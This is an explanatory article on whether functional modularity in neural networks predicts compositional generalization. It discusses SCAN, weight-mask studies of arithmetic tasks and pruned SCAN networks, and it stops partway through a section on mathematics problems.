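# Does functional modularity in networks predict compositional generalization?

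## What modularity and compositional generalization mean, and why one might predict the other

A neural network shows compositional generalization when it behaves correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, a network with this ability that has learned "walk twice" and the verb "jump" can carry out "jump twice" without having seen an example. Some papers call this "systematic generalization". Functional modularity is the degree to which distinct parts of a network carry out distinct functions, regardless of how the network is wired. Modularity might predict compositional generalization because, if one part of a network handles verbs and another handles repetition, the two should work together on a verb that never appeared with "twice" in training.

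If a network's internal structure predicted compositional generalization, researchers could inspect the network instead of testing it on new combinations. Such tests can't cover every combination. Six functions chained six at a time, with repeats allowed, already make 46,656 sequences, and there are vastly more ways to divide those sequences into training and test sets. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) adds that the content of large language models' training data is mostly unknown, so a correct answer on an apparently new combination may come from a combination the model has already seen.

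There is some precedent for judging a network this way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each word of its input, to predict how models would treat unfamiliar inputs when matching brackets and forming English questions. The prediction worked across a population of models, even where causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed the behaviour. The link between modularity and compositional generalization is still a conjecture. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which discusses systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, proposes it as a hypothesis to test.

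### SCAN and the failure on "jump"

Doubts about whether neural networks can handle new combinations go back at least to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that these networks are poor models of the mind because thought is systematic. They meant that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separate systematicity from productivity, the ability to handle expressions longer than any in training.

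*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test. Its dataset, SCAN, is a small artificial language of navigation commands, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. A grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and the outputs are built from six possible actions.

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
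| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Whether SCAN tests composition depends on how its commands are split between training and test. Lake and Baroni used a random split (usually called "simple"), a split by the length of the output, and two "add primitive" splits, in which one command appears only by itself in training and in combination in the test. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, compress it into a list of numbers and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations and ran each five times. The best overall was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains.

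| Split | In training | In the test | Best network on this split | Overall-best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | a random 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | outputs of up to 22 actions | outputs of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Add "turn left" | "turn left" alone; other commands in full | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Add "jump" | "jump" alone; other commands in full | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

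The simple split is easier than it looks. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the new ones right, but it could have done well by joining halves it already knew. Even a training set with 2% of the commands contained every command without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test set, alone or as half of a test item, and contained each about eight times on average. The length split is harder, only partly because the network stops too early. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

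The most instructive result is the contrast between "turn left" and "jump". When "turn left" appears in training only by itself, the action LTURN still occurs in many outputs, because "walk left" and "jump left" also require it. In the other split, JUMP occurs only as the response to "jump" by itself. Lake and Baroni compared the network's vectors for each command and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk" (cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not represented "jump" as the same sort of word. Adding composed examples helped only gradually, whereas a learner that had worked out the rule would not need so many. With eight different combinations of "jump" in training, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

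Even on "turn left", where the network scored 90%, its errors were odd. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that used "and" or "after" to join two parts, one of which was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". So a network can score high on new combinations without using the rule a person would use.

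These figures come from particular recurrent networks trained under particular settings. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) repeated the experiments with early stopping based on a validation set and found that well-tuned models with attention do generalize to some degree. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed the suspicion that "jump" fails because its vector resembles no other verb's. It built new splits in which every word is familiar and only the arrangement is new, such as "around right", and its results strengthened the original conclusion. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, still listed both "jump" and "around right" as outright failures for recurrent networks.

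What the networks lacked, on Lake and Baroni's diagnosis, was the ability to extract rules such as

translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

in which *x* is a variable. Once "jump" can stand in for *x*, "jump twice" needs no further learning. A rule of this kind is also a natural candidate for a module.

### Separate parts and shared parts

Almost any system can be said to have parts unless we first define what counts as a part. Hupkes and colleagues make the same point about language. They argue that the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement is formally empty on its own, since a dictionary that lists every sentence as a single part satisfies it.

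One option is to look at the wiring. Structural modularity means that a network's units fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse ones between groups. It is easy to measure and easy to build in, but it is a poor guide to what the groups do. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of 25 neurons, gave each group an image of a different handwritten digit, and varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the groups. For such a network the standard measure of structural modularity is

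*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*),

which runs from 0 when every cross-connection is present to 0.5 when none is. The task required each group to recognize its own digit and to learn one extra bit about the other group's. Yet at *Q* above 0.4, which means fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections, the groups still showed only weak specialization, and it rose sharply only near the maximum.

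The alternative is to start from the functions and ask which weights perform them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, take this route with weight masks, learned sets of zeros and ones that keep or remove each weight of a frozen network. They distinguish two properties:

- Specialization: the network uses different weights for different functions.
- Reuse: the network uses the same weights for the same function wherever that function is needed.

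Both come in degrees, and neither implies the other. Csordás and colleagues also distinguish reuse from composition. A network can combine parts properly while holding several copies of the same part, or reuse weights without combining them.

Much later work measures specialization but calls it modularity. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses the term "structural compositionality" for a network that breaks a task into simpler functions and carries them out in modular subnetworks. This is mostly a matter of specialization, and Lepori and colleagues compare their test to the specialization measure of the weight-mask study. Citations also conflate specialization with reuse. *Position* (2026), which proposes that generative models should produce network weights, cites Csordás and colleagues, among others, for the claim that networks decompose into sub-circuits for "reusable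 functions", but the abstract by Csordás and colleagues reports that common networks fail to reuse submodules.

A toy example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the training commands are "walk", "run" and "look", each alone and with "twice", and "jump" only alone. One network, the repeater, has a part that turns a verb into an action and another part that repeats any action it receives when "twice" is present. A second network, the detector, has the same verb part and a separate part for each of "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice". The first of these outputs WALK WALK when it detects "walk twice", and the other two work the same way. Both networks get every training command right.

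Both networks also have separable parts. Removing the copying part from the repeater makes every command with "twice" fail but spares the single verbs. Removing the "walk twice" part from the detector network makes only "walk twice" fail, which if anything looks more modular. Testing "twice" as a whole doesn't distinguish the networks either. In the detector network, a search for all the weights that "twice" commands need would return the three detectors together. Removing them would make every "twice" command fail and spare the single verbs, so the experimenter would conclude that the network has a module for repetition. One can distinguish the networks only by comparing the weights behind "walk twice" with those behind "run twice", because the repeater uses the same copying weights for both commands while the detector network uses separate weights for each.

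When both networks are given "jump twice", the repeater turns "jump" into JUMP and copies it. The detector network's parts are fully distinct, but none of them responds to this pair of words, so it produces a single JUMP at best.

### From parts to new combinations

The expectation that modular networks generalize therefore rests on more than the existence of modules. Spelled out, it needs four things:

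1. The network has parts that each carry out one function.
2. The same part carries out its function in every context that calls for it.
3. Each part's output has a form that the next part can use.
4. Something sends outputs to the right parts in the right order, including for combinations absent from training.

If all four conditions hold, a new combination contains nothing new for any single part, so the network should get it right. Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold.

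A network may not form separate parts for separate functions, because training rewards correct outputs and the network can produce those by storing templates of whole inputs. Lepori and colleagues describe such a network as having learned the conjunction of two functions rather than their composition, so that no subset of its weights computes one without the other. Building separate compartments into the architecture does not guarantee that they will specialize strongly either, as the weak specialization in Béna and Goodman's networks shows.

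Where parts do form, the network may keep several copies of one function, each tied to its own context. Csordás and colleagues describe a network that must compute both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e*. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* come from the same range, the sum *c* + *d* covers a wider one. A single shared multiplier would be trained on these larger numbers and could then handle them in *a* × *b* as well, whereas two separate multipliers would each handle only the range they were trained on. Something similar happens with stored facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on synthetic facts until long after they had memorized the training examples. On out-of-distribution tests, the models learned to compare facts but not to chain them, and the study traces the difference to where the network stores facts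 and how it applies them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) explains that shallow layers look up the first fact in a chain, but the deeper layers that must look up the second have not been trained to take that intermediate result as an input, so the network cannot chain the two facts even though it has stored both.

A mismatch between one part's output and the next part's input is the easiest of these failures to overlook, since every part works when tested by itself. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, isolated it with functions that each map one of eight symbols to another. They divided the functions into two groups and, in one version of the task, trained networks on chains of functions from a single group, then tested them on chains that alternated between the groups. A transformer and a variant designed for this kind of problem both averaged 75% on the test chains, but only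 20% of the transformer's 25 training runs and 32% of the variant's runs passed 95%. In a failed run of the variant, the symbol 6 had two different internal vectors, one for each group of functions. Functions in one group had never received the other group's vector during training, so they could not process it. Successful runs had a single shared vector for each symbol. Because the architecture and task were the same in both cases, this is encouraging for the idea of judging a network by its internals. But the runs differed in how the functions' outputs were represented, which a measure of how separate the functions are would not detect. The isolated vector for "jump" in Lake and Baroni's network may be the same problem, since even if the network had a repeat operation, it might not have worked on "jump".

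The remaining requirement is routing, or getting information to the right module. In an ordinary network, information moves only through weights, which also transform it. Csordás and colleagues propose in their weight-mask study that this is one reason networks rarely reuse functions. They suggest that training seldom finds the special arrangement of weights needed to send data to a shared module unaltered, and that learning a second copy of the function is easier. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, treat communication between modules as an open problem even for architectures with modules built in. Neural module networks, which assemble a computation from modules for operations such as comparing, generalize well to new combinations when given the correct layout, but less reliably when they also have to learn it. But modules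 that exchange information too freely can lose their specialization.

### Four pairings

A network may or may not be modular and may or may not generalize compositionally, and these four combinations differ in how much evidence they provide about whether modularity predicts generalization.

By this argument, a modular network should generalize. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares three networks trained on a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped function that can be computed by applying a quadratic function to each input and combining the results. The network with a separate channel for each input learned the quadratics and remained accurate on inputs far outside the training range, whereas a fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer did not. However, the experimenters built in the channels to match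 the structure of the task, so the result shows that having the right modules can be enough, but not whether training would find them unaided.

A modular network that fails to generalize compositionally, such as the detector network, counts against the claim that separate parts are sufficient. Such networks are also a reason not to infer a network's structure from its test scores. Lepori and colleagues imagine a system that represents colour and shape separately and combines them, but still classifies a blue circle as a red circle because it has a strong prior for red.

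A network with no suitable modules can still generalize when the test is less novel than it appears. Pruthi and colleagues trained transformers to produce the final result of a chain of string operations, then tested them on chains absent from training. The models often did well, but different chains can amount to the same function. For example, if a string's most frequent character is a vowel, picking out the vowels and taking the most frequent character give the same result in either order. When Pruthi and colleagues removed such overlaps between training and test, accuracy fell to near zero. They did not look for modules in these networks, so some may have existed. Still, the result shows that a network can pass a test of new combinations without recombining anything, and any study that compares modularity with test scores has to rule this out.

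The last pairing, a network without modules that fails to generalize, agrees with the prediction but supports it only weakly, because networks fail for many reasons. Lake and Baroni's "jump" networks might be an example, or they might have had usable parts that could not accept "jump". Their accuracy would be the same either way. Showing that modularity predicts compositional generalization would require comparing many networks that differ in modularity and finding that the more modular ones do better on combinations that are new in function as well as in wording. The measure of modularity would also have to account for whether modules are reused, because otherwise the detector network would get the highest score.

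## Arithmetic networks that separate operations but do not reuse them

In their weight-mask study, Csordás and colleagues measured specialization and reuse separately, on arithmetic tasks simple enough to know in advance which weights a network should share. Their networks partly separated addition from multiplication. But when the same kinds of networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers, they learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing it.

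### How a weight mask finds a subnetwork

Earlier methods looked for modules by grouping a network's units, or artificial neurons. Csordás and colleagues work with individual weights instead, because two functions can pass through the same units and still use different weights. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target function, usually by selecting the training examples that require it, such as all the additions.
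3. Give each weight *wᵢ* an adjustable number *lᵢ*, called a logit. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(*lᵢ*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*lᵢ*)), which starts at 0.9.
4. Draw random masks with these probabilities, run the masked network on the target examples, and adjust the logits to reduce the errors while removing as many weights as possible.
5. Keep every weight whose final probability is above 0.5 and set the others to zero.

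The fourth step is the difficult one because each mask value has to be exactly 0 or 1. A fractional mask could rescale the weights and so build a new function instead of finding an existing one. But gradient descent, the usual training method, relies on calculating how a small change in each logit would change the error. When mask values jump from 0 to 1, a small change in a logit usually leaves the mask, and therefore the error, unchanged.

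Csordás and colleagues solve this in two stages. The first, called Gumbel-Sigmoid sampling, draws two random numbers *U*₁ and *U*₂ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes

*sᵢ* = σ((*lᵢ* − log(log *U*₁ / log *U*₂)) / τ),

where τ is a "temperature", set to 1. The result lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the logit. The second stage, a straight-through estimator, rounds it:

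*bᵢ* = [**1**(*sᵢ* > 0.5) − *sᵢ*]_stop + *sᵢ*.

Here **1**(...) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. When the network runs, the two copies of *sᵢ* cancel and *bᵢ* is exactly 0 or 1. Backpropagation differentiates only the last *sᵢ*, so the logit gets a usable gradient. The network uses *wᵢbᵢ* in place of *wᵢ*.

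This sampling keeps each weight with the intended probability, σ(*lᵢ*), at any temperature. The value *sᵢ* exceeds 0.5 exactly when *lᵢ* > log(log *U*₁ / log *U*₂), which rearranges to *U*₂^(e^*lᵢ*) < *U*₁. Because *U*₁ and *U*₂ are uniform random numbers, this happens with probability 1 − 1/(e^*lᵢ* + 1) = σ(*lᵢ*).

To remove unneeded weights, Csordás and colleagues add a penalty *r* = α Σ *lᵢ* to the training error. The penalty pushes every logit down, so a weight stays in the mask only if removing it would raise the error enough. If α is too small, unneeded weights stay in every mask and functions seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask loses weights that the function needs. They set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy starts to drop, then lowering it until accuracy is adequate again, for example above 95% of the original.

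A trained mask identifies weights that are sufficient for a function. Inverting the mask removes those weights, which tests whether another function depends on them. If multiplication still works without the addition weights, it has its own weights. If multiplication fails, the result is harder to interpret, because losing a few essential shared weights can break it.

Masking could also create a function that the network never used. Hattie Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that masks alone can extract non-trivial performance from random, untrained weights. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking roughly half of a trained network, either the early layers or the late ones, and leaving the rest intact. In almost every case accuracy dropped only a little, so the masked layers were still producing values that the intact layers could use. The exception was a large network on the double-addition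 task described below, but a smaller version behaved like the others.

### Two measures of overlap

For two masks that keep the sets of weights *A* and *B*, Csordás and colleagues measure sharing by intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoMin):

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

IoMin = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

Suppose that an addition mask keeps 100 weights, a multiplication mask keeps 380, and 60 weights are in both. The two masks together cover 420 weights, so IoU is 60/420, or about 0.14, while IoMin is 60/100, or 0.60. Even if all 100 addition weights were also multiplication weights, IoU would only reach 100/380, or about 0.26, but IoMin would be 1. A low IoU can therefore just mean that one function needs many more weights than the other. IoMin avoids this by measuring how much of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. In statistics, it is called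 the Szymkiewicz–Simpson or overlap coefficient (Csordás, 2023, *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models*).

Neither number has a set threshold above which two functions count as shared. If the 100 and the 380 weights in the example were picked at random from a layer of 1,000, they would have 38 weights in common on average, for an IoMin of 0.38. Csordás and colleagues do not rely on overlap alone, for the similar reason that it is unclear how much sharing to expect. They rely more on how accuracy changes when they remove a set of weights.

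The masks are fairly stable. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same function in image classifiers, the average IoU was 93%. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* compared weight masks with measures of specialization based on retraining and on correlation, and all three agreed qualitatively.

### Addition and multiplication with shared inputs and outputs

The first task tests specialization. A network receives two two-digit numbers and a signal to either add or multiply them, and must give the last two digits of the answer (the answer modulo 100). Both operations use the same input and output units, which favours sharing from the start, so any separation has to come from training.

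Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, in which information passes once through a stack of layers, and an LSTM. In both, the masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. They interpret the lower overlap in the hidden layers as some bias towards specialization, and suggest that the operations may share weights in the input and output layers partly because those layers select which operation to perform.

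The errors of the masked networks are informative too. This is what each network produced when its mask was for one operation and the problem called for the other:

| Network | Mask | Problem | Gave the sum | Gave the product | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | multiplication | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Feedforward | multiplication | addition | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| LSTM | addition | multiplication | 21% | 3% | 75% |
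| LSTM | multiplication | addition | 2% | 28% | 70% |

The feedforward network with an addition mask adds even when the input calls for a product. The masked LSTM mostly gives answers that are neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations are more intertwined.

Inverted masks show that even the feedforward network is only partly specialized, without two modules that could be removed independently. Without the addition weights, it still got 69% of multiplications right but only 13% of additions, as one would expect from partly separate modules. Without the multiplication weights, however, it got only 20% of additions and 17% of multiplications right. Multiplication uses so many more weights that removing them probably takes away much of what addition needs. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less.

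The amount of overlap also depends on network size. Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small to fit the task well tend to share more weights, so they used much larger networks than the task required, with five layers of 2,000 units.

### The same addition in two places

The second task, double addition, tests reuse. The network receives four numbers and must output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again modulo 100. Each pair has its own input and output units, but the operation and the range of numbers are the same for both. A network that reused its weights would send both pairs through a single adder.

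Csordás and colleagues presented the pairs in three ways. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other. One LSTM received both pairs together for six steps and gave both sums at the end. A second LSTM, which they call "forced", received the first pair for three steps and gave its sum, then did the same with the second pair. The accuracies below are percentages, and guessing would score about 1%.

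| Network | Tested on | All weights | Only pair 1's weights | Pair 1's weights removed | Only pair 2's weights | Pair 2's weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| Feedforward | pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM | pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM | pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM (forced) | pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
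| LSTM (forced) | pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 96 | 100 | 3 |

With pair 1's weights removed, the networks still added pair 2 correctly 94% to 100% of the time. If both pairs had depended on one adder, removing it would have made the networks fail on both. Pair 1's failure is weaker evidence of separate adders, because the inverted mask also cuts the connections from pair 1's inputs and to its outputs.

Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test but applied the inversion only to the hidden layers, keeping the input and output connections that the full task needs. The ordinary LSTM still showed a clear separation, scoring 97% to 99% on the surviving pair and 16% on the other. The feedforward network scored only 62% to 63% on the surviving pair and 7% to 8% on the other, so its two adders look less independent than the main table suggests.

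In a further variation, the input and output layers had no mask, and networks with inverted hidden masks still scored around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights were missing. Csordás and colleagues infer that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each do the addition, but they leave the cause open. This could complicate the interpretation of the whole experiment, because if there are spare adders, the two masks might have selected different ones by chance, even though either could have served both pairs.

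A control experiment makes that unlikely. Csordás and colleagues took a trained feedforward network and copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the pairs. The new masks shared almost all of their hidden weights. The method can therefore detect sharing where it exists, and two masks for the same computation don't select different copies of it. I think the control also matters because it shows that one adder can serve both pairs in this architecture, although ordinary training did not find that solution.

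### Whether the test of reuse is fair

Requiring two additions at once would be a poor test of whether a network reuses an adder. A feedforward network would need two adders, because each hidden unit holds only one value in a single pass. The feedforward network therefore received the pairs separately. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step and could add one pair after the other, but when both pairs are present throughout, nothing favours this over adding them in parallel.

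The forced LSTM removes this reason for having two adders, since it adds only one pair at a time. It still learned two largely separate sets of weights, with accuracies of 96% and 99% on the remaining pair when the other pair's weights were removed, so simultaneous processing does not explain the duplication. The forced version is also an imperfect test, because its internal state carries over from the first pair to the second, so the second addition starts from different conditions. The separation was also less clear when the inversion was confined to the hidden layers, where removing pair 2's weights lowered accuracy on pair 1 to 76% and left pair 2 at 42%.

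The task also doesn't favor a single adder, because the networks are large and both pairs have plenty of examples, so there is no penalty for learning a second one. The experiment therefore measures what training produces by default, not what it could produce if capacity or data were limited. The default still matters for generalization, because a network with two adders has to learn every sum twice, and practice on one pair doesn't help with the other. Double addition doesn't test new combinations, but the same study tests them with SCAN.

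### Sharing when space runs out

Csordás and colleagues used permuted MNIST to strain network capacity somewhat. In this series of tasks, a network classifies images of handwritten digits whose pixels have been scrambled in a fixed way that differs from task to task. A network that has learned the first task needs only a new first layer to undo the next scrambling, and can keep all its later layers.

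They trained a four-layer network on 11 scramblings in turn. After each task they froze the weights that its mask had kept, reset the rest, and trained the reset weights together with a new mask. They reset the first layer every time instead of freezing it, so that earlier tasks could not use up the space needed for unscrambling. The later layers could therefore have shared all their weights across tasks, but they shared less than 20% while free space remained. Sharing rose in a layer only once it had filled up, which happened first in the small output layer.

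The network could reuse its old weights when the experimenters favoured them. In another run, they started each new mask with a probability of about 0.88 for weights from the previous task and about 0.27 for unused ones, and sharing in the later layers increased considerably. But this requires knowing beforehand which weights the new task should reuse, and Csordás and colleagues point out that one usually doesn't know this. They conclude in their conference slides that modules "tend to resist sharing".

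### Why a network learns the same function twice

Csordás and colleagues conclude from these experiments that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are located than on how similar the functions are. Addition and multiplication overlap most in the layers next to their common inputs and outputs, while two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs overlap very little. These two tasks differ in both function and location, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. The control with copied weights isolates it better because only the connections at either end change. The function stays the same, yet the hidden layers go from sharing little to sharing almost everything.

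Csordás and colleagues attribute the duplication to the difficulty of routing data to a shared module. In double addition, the first layer multiplies pair 1 by one block of weights and pair 2 by another. A single adder can serve both pairs only if the two blocks turn the same numbers into the same internal values, most simply by having identical weights. The blocks start with different random weights, and nothing in the training error rewards making them match. Each block only has to produce values that some adder can use, and that adder can be different for each pair.

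Later evidence mostly fits this account. In CTL++, the test with chains of symbol functions, Csordás and colleagues expected common input and output weights to be enough to give all functions a common format for symbols. But when networks were trained on chains alternating between two groups of functions and tested on chains from a single group, a transformer averaged 21% and the specially designed variant 34%. An important exception was an LSTM that reads the chain in both directions, which averaged 95%, so the difficulty is not the same for every ordinary network. Another version of the test let some functions receive symbols from two otherwise separate paths, which encourages a common format. The specially designed variant reached 100% only when half of the 32 functions received symbols from both paths and most of the eight symbols reached them from both.

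In the weight-mask study, Csordás and colleagues doubt that the usual form of attention is enough to solve the problem, even though it moves information between positions in a transformer. A transformer can compute *a* × *b* + *c* × *d* by using the same multiplier at two positions in one layer. In *a* × *b* × *c*, however, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which normally has its own weights. Some transformers share weights across all layers, but attention then delivers whole vectors to one large block and cannot direct data between the modules inside it. The transformer that did badly in CTL++ shared its weights in this way.

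If routing is the main obstacle, learned parts should work in new combinations once someone supplies the routes. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracts subnetworks for addition, multiplication and squaring from a single sparse network and combines them to compute *a*(*a* + *b*), which also equals *a*² + *ab*. It builds one pathway for each form of the expression, and both reconstruct the function with the masks and weights fixed. However, the pathways were specified by hand, so the network supplied reusable parts but not the ability to route information between them.

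## SCAN: pruned networks that fail on new combinations

Double addition only requires a network to do the same thing twice, so Csordás and colleagues used SCAN to study new combinations of familiar parts. They trained networks on every kind of command, so that the networks could carry out both "walk twice" and "jump twice", and then removed the weights that a narrower set of commands did not need. The pruned networks did much worse on combinations outside the narrower set. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. This is plausible, but pruning could also break a network that had learned general rules.

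### Training on everything, then pruning on less

Csordás and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM like Lake and Baroni's and a small transformer with three layers to read the command and three to produce the actions. They trained both on the "simple" split for 25,000 steps and froze the weights. For each of the other splits ("turn left", "jump" and length), they then trained a mask on the training set and ran the masked network on the test set. As a control, they trained a mask on the full problem and ran the resulting network on the same test sets.

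In the "jump" split, the mask's training data contain "jump" only by itself, but they contain "walk twice", "run twice" and so on in full. The mask therefore has to keep the weights that turn "jump" into JUMP and the weights that handle "twice" for other verbs. If the network has one general operation for "twice", that operation survives and "jump twice" should still work. If the network instead has special weights for "jump twice", the penalty on weights removes them because nothing in the mask's training data requires them. In their conference slides, Csordás and colleagues label the weights that the full-problem mask keeps and the "jump" mask drops as "responsible for complex JUMP".

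The experiment measures whether the weights the network uses for one set of commands are enough for another set that follows the same rules. It doesn't test generalization in the usual sense, because only the mask is new to the test combinations. The simple split's training set is a random 80% of all commands, so the frozen network had already been trained on about four in five of them.

The study plots the accuracies as bars without stating their values, but its text gives the order:

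| Weights trained on | Mask trained on | Accuracy on the split's test set |
|---|---|---|
| simple split | full problem | highest |
| simple split | the split's own training set | much lower |
| the split's own training set | no mask | lowest |

The control mask shows that pruning does not ruin these networks in general. Accuracy also dropped only a little when Csordás and colleagues masked just half of the SCAN transformer, so the transformer's mask probably did not create a new function.

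It is harder to tell how much of the ability to combine "jump" survived the pruning, because the study's appendix describes the masked networks' advantage over directly trained ones as marginal in one sentence and significant in another. Whatever its size, the advantage means that the weights kept for other commands helped somewhat with the missing combinations, though the networks shared too few weights between combinations to generalize well.

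### A poor representation or a missing rule

Csordás and colleagues designed the experiment to separate two explanations for why networks fail on SCAN:

- Poor representation: the network has learned the right procedure but can't apply it to the new case. In the "jump" split, it may have had too little evidence that "jump" is a verb like "walk". In the length split, small errors may build up in its internal state as the output gets longer.
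- Missing rule: the network has no general procedure. It has learned to recognize patterns that call for a particular action at a particular point, so a new combination is a new pattern and needs new weights.

A network with the right procedure but a poor representation and a network without the rule can both get every training command right, which leaves no training errors to correct. They can also have similar test scores. But the first network uses the same weights for "twice" wherever it occurs, while the second might not.

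Training on the full data is meant to rule out poor representation as the cause of failure. The frozen network was trained on "jump" in many combinations, so it could have learned that "jump" behaves like other verbs. Csordás and colleagues also left the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) unmasked, so the vector for "jump" did not change after full training. Each split's training set contains enough information to work out all of SCAN's rules. The researchers argue that if the network had stored those rules in reusable weights, the mask would have kept them.

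At most, this shows that a poor representation is not the only problem. It also concerns networks trained on all the data, while those in Lake and Baroni's experiment trained only on the "jump" split and may have had both problems. Their vector for "jump" was unlike that of any other verb, which full training should fix.

The earlier paper *Rearranging the Familiar* changed the test to use only familiar words, so a network has no new embedding to learn. To interpret "around right", for example, it has to use the symmetry between "left" and "right" throughout the language. Hupkes and colleagues report that these splits produced considerably more evidence of systematic generalization than the originals, although the models still did not learn compositionally. This suggests that some of the trouble with "jump" came from its being new to combinations, but not all of it. They also describe a later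 test of convolutional networks, which process a sequence through sliding windows. These networks handled new combinations better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

### The output weights for JUMP

Csordás and colleagues also looked at which weights the "jump" mask removed from the LSTM. The most visible difference was in the last layer of the decoder, the half of the network that produces the actions. This layer scores each possible action by taking a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity, and the mask had removed almost half of the weights used to score JUMP.

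They take this as a sign of pattern recognition, in which different hidden units detect different situations where JUMP is the right output, and the last layer combines their outputs. A mask that has to produce JUMP only for the command "jump" can drop the connections from all the other detectors. A network that followed the rule would instead store the verb's action as a variable and copy it as often as the command requires.

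The removed weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a network that follows the rules perfectly needs some output weights that serve only JUMP. For the command "jump", JUMP has to get the highest score at one step. For "jump around right", it has to do so at four steps, each after a right turn, and the hidden units may have different activities each time. A mask trained on "jump" alone could remove weights that matter only at those other steps. The rest of the network might still follow a general rule and send the right information to the output layer, which could no longer turn it into the correct action.

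Csordás and colleagues guarded against this problem in the same study's experiment on image classifiers. To find the weights that serve a single class of image, they trained a mask on all the other classes, but they fixed the output layer's mask to one trained on the full dataset so that the missing class would keep its connections to the output. On SCAN they exempted only the word embeddings. Exempting the output layer too would show whether "jump twice" fails because of the hidden layers or only because of the output layer.

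The "turn left" split offers some indirect evidence, because trimming output weights should do little harm there, since many training commands require LTURN. Lake and Baroni's network scored 90% on this split with direct training, and the masked networks did better than directly trained ones on every split. If the networks in the two studies are comparable, the masked ones can't have lost much on "turn left", and most of the damage must be on the "jump" and length splits.

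### Easy and hard mathematics

To see whether the result extends beyond a toy language, Csordás and colleagues repeated the procedure on the Mathematics Dataset, which David Saxton and colleagues published in 2019. It contains 56 kinds of high-school problem, written out as text, with training examples at three levels of difficulty. They chose five kinds that a transformer could solve well but not trivially:

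| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract | difference between 1801791.2422 and −0.7 | 1801791.9422 |
| Solve a linear equation | −719*o* + 3179*o* + 135275 = −628*o* − 777*o* | *o* = −35 |
| Differentiate | 30595*j*⁴ + 254*j*³ + 1559873 | 122380*j*³ + 762*j*² |
| Sort | −3/5, −1355.6, 703, 2, −2/3 | −1355.6, −2/3, −3/5, 2, 703 |
| Collect terms | −26*v* − 67 + 29*v* + 12*v* − 3 − 155 | 15*v* − 225 |

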